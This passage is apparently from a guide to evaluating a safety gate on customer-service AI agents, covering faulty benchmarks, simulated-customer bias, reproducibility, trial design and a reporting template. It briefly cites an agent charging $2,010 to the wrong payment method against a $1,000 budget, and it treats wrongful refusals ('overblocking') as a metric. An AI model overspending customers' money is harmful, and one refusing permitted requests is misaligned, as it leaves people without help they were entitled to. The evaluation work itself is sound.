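A precise estimate can still be wrong if the benchmark is faulty. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of her other flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The answer key required 1628, so the benchmark marked the episode as a failure, even though the database and all five expected tool calls were correct.

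Such faults can strongly affect reliability scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused frontier agents' pass^5 to be underestimated by nearly 50%. A task that no agent can pass fails with or without the gate, so including it makes any measured effect smaller than the real one. If 10% of tasks are broken in this way, a gain of 10 points on the working tasks appears as 9 points overall.

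Running each reference solution through the scorer before the trial catches some of these faults. When many runs of a task all fail, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends treating the task or the scorer as probably faulty until someone has checked.

Reviewers should read a sample of successes as well as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorted 150 recorded failures into real agent failures, scoring errors, broken tasks and unclear cases. Reviewing only failures can find successes that the benchmark missed, but not runs that the benchmark wrongly passed. In a gate trial, the wrongly passed runs matter most because they include unsafe successes.

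Simulated customers are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while the people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

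The effect of a simulated customer on the agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. Across groups of easy and hard tasks, the success rate differed from the rate with people by an average of 9.6 points with GPT-4o and 17.2 points with GPT-5.1, a newer model, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate customers better. Success rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1 points. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that results depend on which model plays the customer.

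These errors may not cancel out when the same simulated customer talks to both versions, because people and models react differently to a refusal. A simulated customer probably gives the required "yes" promptly and accepts an explanation, whereas a real one might argue, answer vaguely or leave. Simulated trials could therefore overstate recovery. Repeating the trial with a second model as the customer, and a small part of it with people, would show how much the result depends on the simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues' participants were paid to play a role, so even they had less at stake than real customers.

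Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also overstate protection, because a real attacker can adapt to the gate.

Nobody can reproduce a live run exactly. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) lists the parts that can change between runs, including the model's weights, the prompts, the tools and the documents the agent retrieves. Fixing the random seed isn't enough to make runs identical. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests with the same models and seeds on different hardware, Phi-4-mini proposed the same action in 96% of cases but gave the same version number in only 61%.

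A repeat of the trial should therefore produce similar rates, not identical conversations. Other researchers can still check the scoring if the records are complete, including both the model responses and the tool results. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system replayed recorded model responses without calling a live model, but only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system didn't substitute the recorded tool results.

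### Step 7: protect real users and the comparison

A randomized trial needs an acceptable alternative to the gate. Leaving some customers with an unchecked agent may be reasonable for address changes but not for large payments. For those, the company can compare the gate with its current practice, such as staff approval.

Randomizing by user is usually safer than randomizing by session. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied the logs of a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. When a session failed, the user's next session repeated the request 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% when it succeeded. If a trial randomized each session separately, a customer blocked by the gate could return, get the ungated agent and succeed. The trial would then count the same problem as a failure for one version and a success for the other. Randomizing by session suits one-off visitors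 whom the company couldn't recognize if they returned.

The analysis has to use the same unit as the randomization. Ren and Ahn split their users into two random halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any significant difference was a false alarm. A test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift a rate. A test that grouped exchanges by user, with thresholds calibrated on other splits, raised at least one in 4.5%. A company can check its own analysis this way on old logs before the trial begins.

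Grouping by user also shows that a test with modest traffic can reliably detect only large changes. Ren and Ahn's test had 80% power to detect a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed responses, which would almost double the usual rate of 3.6%.

In the logs, users were more likely to come back within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), many to repeat the request. A trial that counted return visits as satisfaction could therefore score a gate higher for blocking people. Ren and Ahn removed 16.1% of the raw traffic because it came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested prompts. A trial should set its exclusion rules before it starts and apply them to both groups.

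Checking a trial's results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false positives. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Using a p-value threshold of 0.016 at each check brings it back to about 5%. The company can instead wait to test for a difference until the trial reaches the planned number of users.

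**Harm limits.** Stopping a trial for harm should take less evidence than declaring a benefit. Suppose the company will tolerate one serious violation per 1,000 sessions. If that were the true rate, the chance of three or more violations in the first 500 sessions would be about 1.4%, so it would be sensible to pause at three. Wrong refusals need a limit too, especially for urgent requests such as blocking a stolen card.

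Some harms are too serious to allow during a trial just to count how often they happen. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a simulated airline episode in which an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. During a live trial, fixed caps on amounts and a ban on irreversible actions without staff approval should apply to both groups.

### A reporting template

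The completed template should fit on one page. Where the researchers did not measure something, the entry should read "not measured".

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | Main outcome, smallest difference worth acting on, date of the protocol |
| Design | Replay, dry run, simulated trial or randomized trial; unit of randomization |
| Agent | Model and version, harness, tools, settings, turn limit |
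| Gate | Rules or prompt, calls checked, data read, refusal message, retry limit, behavior when the gate fails |
| Tasks | Number of different tasks, runs of each, share that needs a change, tasks the rule writers had seen |
| Customers | Real users, or the model that simulated them |
| Controls | Result for each control version and for the domain where the researchers expected no effect |
| Scoring | Who or what counted violations, the definitions used, agreement with human reviewers |
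| Success | Success, safe success and unsafe success for each version, with the paired difference and its interval |
| Violations | Total, episodes affected, state-changing calls executed; upper limit if the total is zero |
| Overblocking | Permitted calls refused out of permitted calls proposed; episodes affected |
| Recovery | Episodes with a refusal, successes among them, success on the same tasks without the gate |
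| Cost | Model calls, tokens and seconds per episode and per safe success; approval requests and waiting time |
| Revalidation | Facts rechecked, outdated actions stopped, valid plans discarded |
| Faults | Gate crashes, broken tasks, exclusions for each version with reasons |
| Changes | Every departure from the protocol, including early stopping |
| Records | Where to find the logs, rules, prompts, tool results and scoring code |
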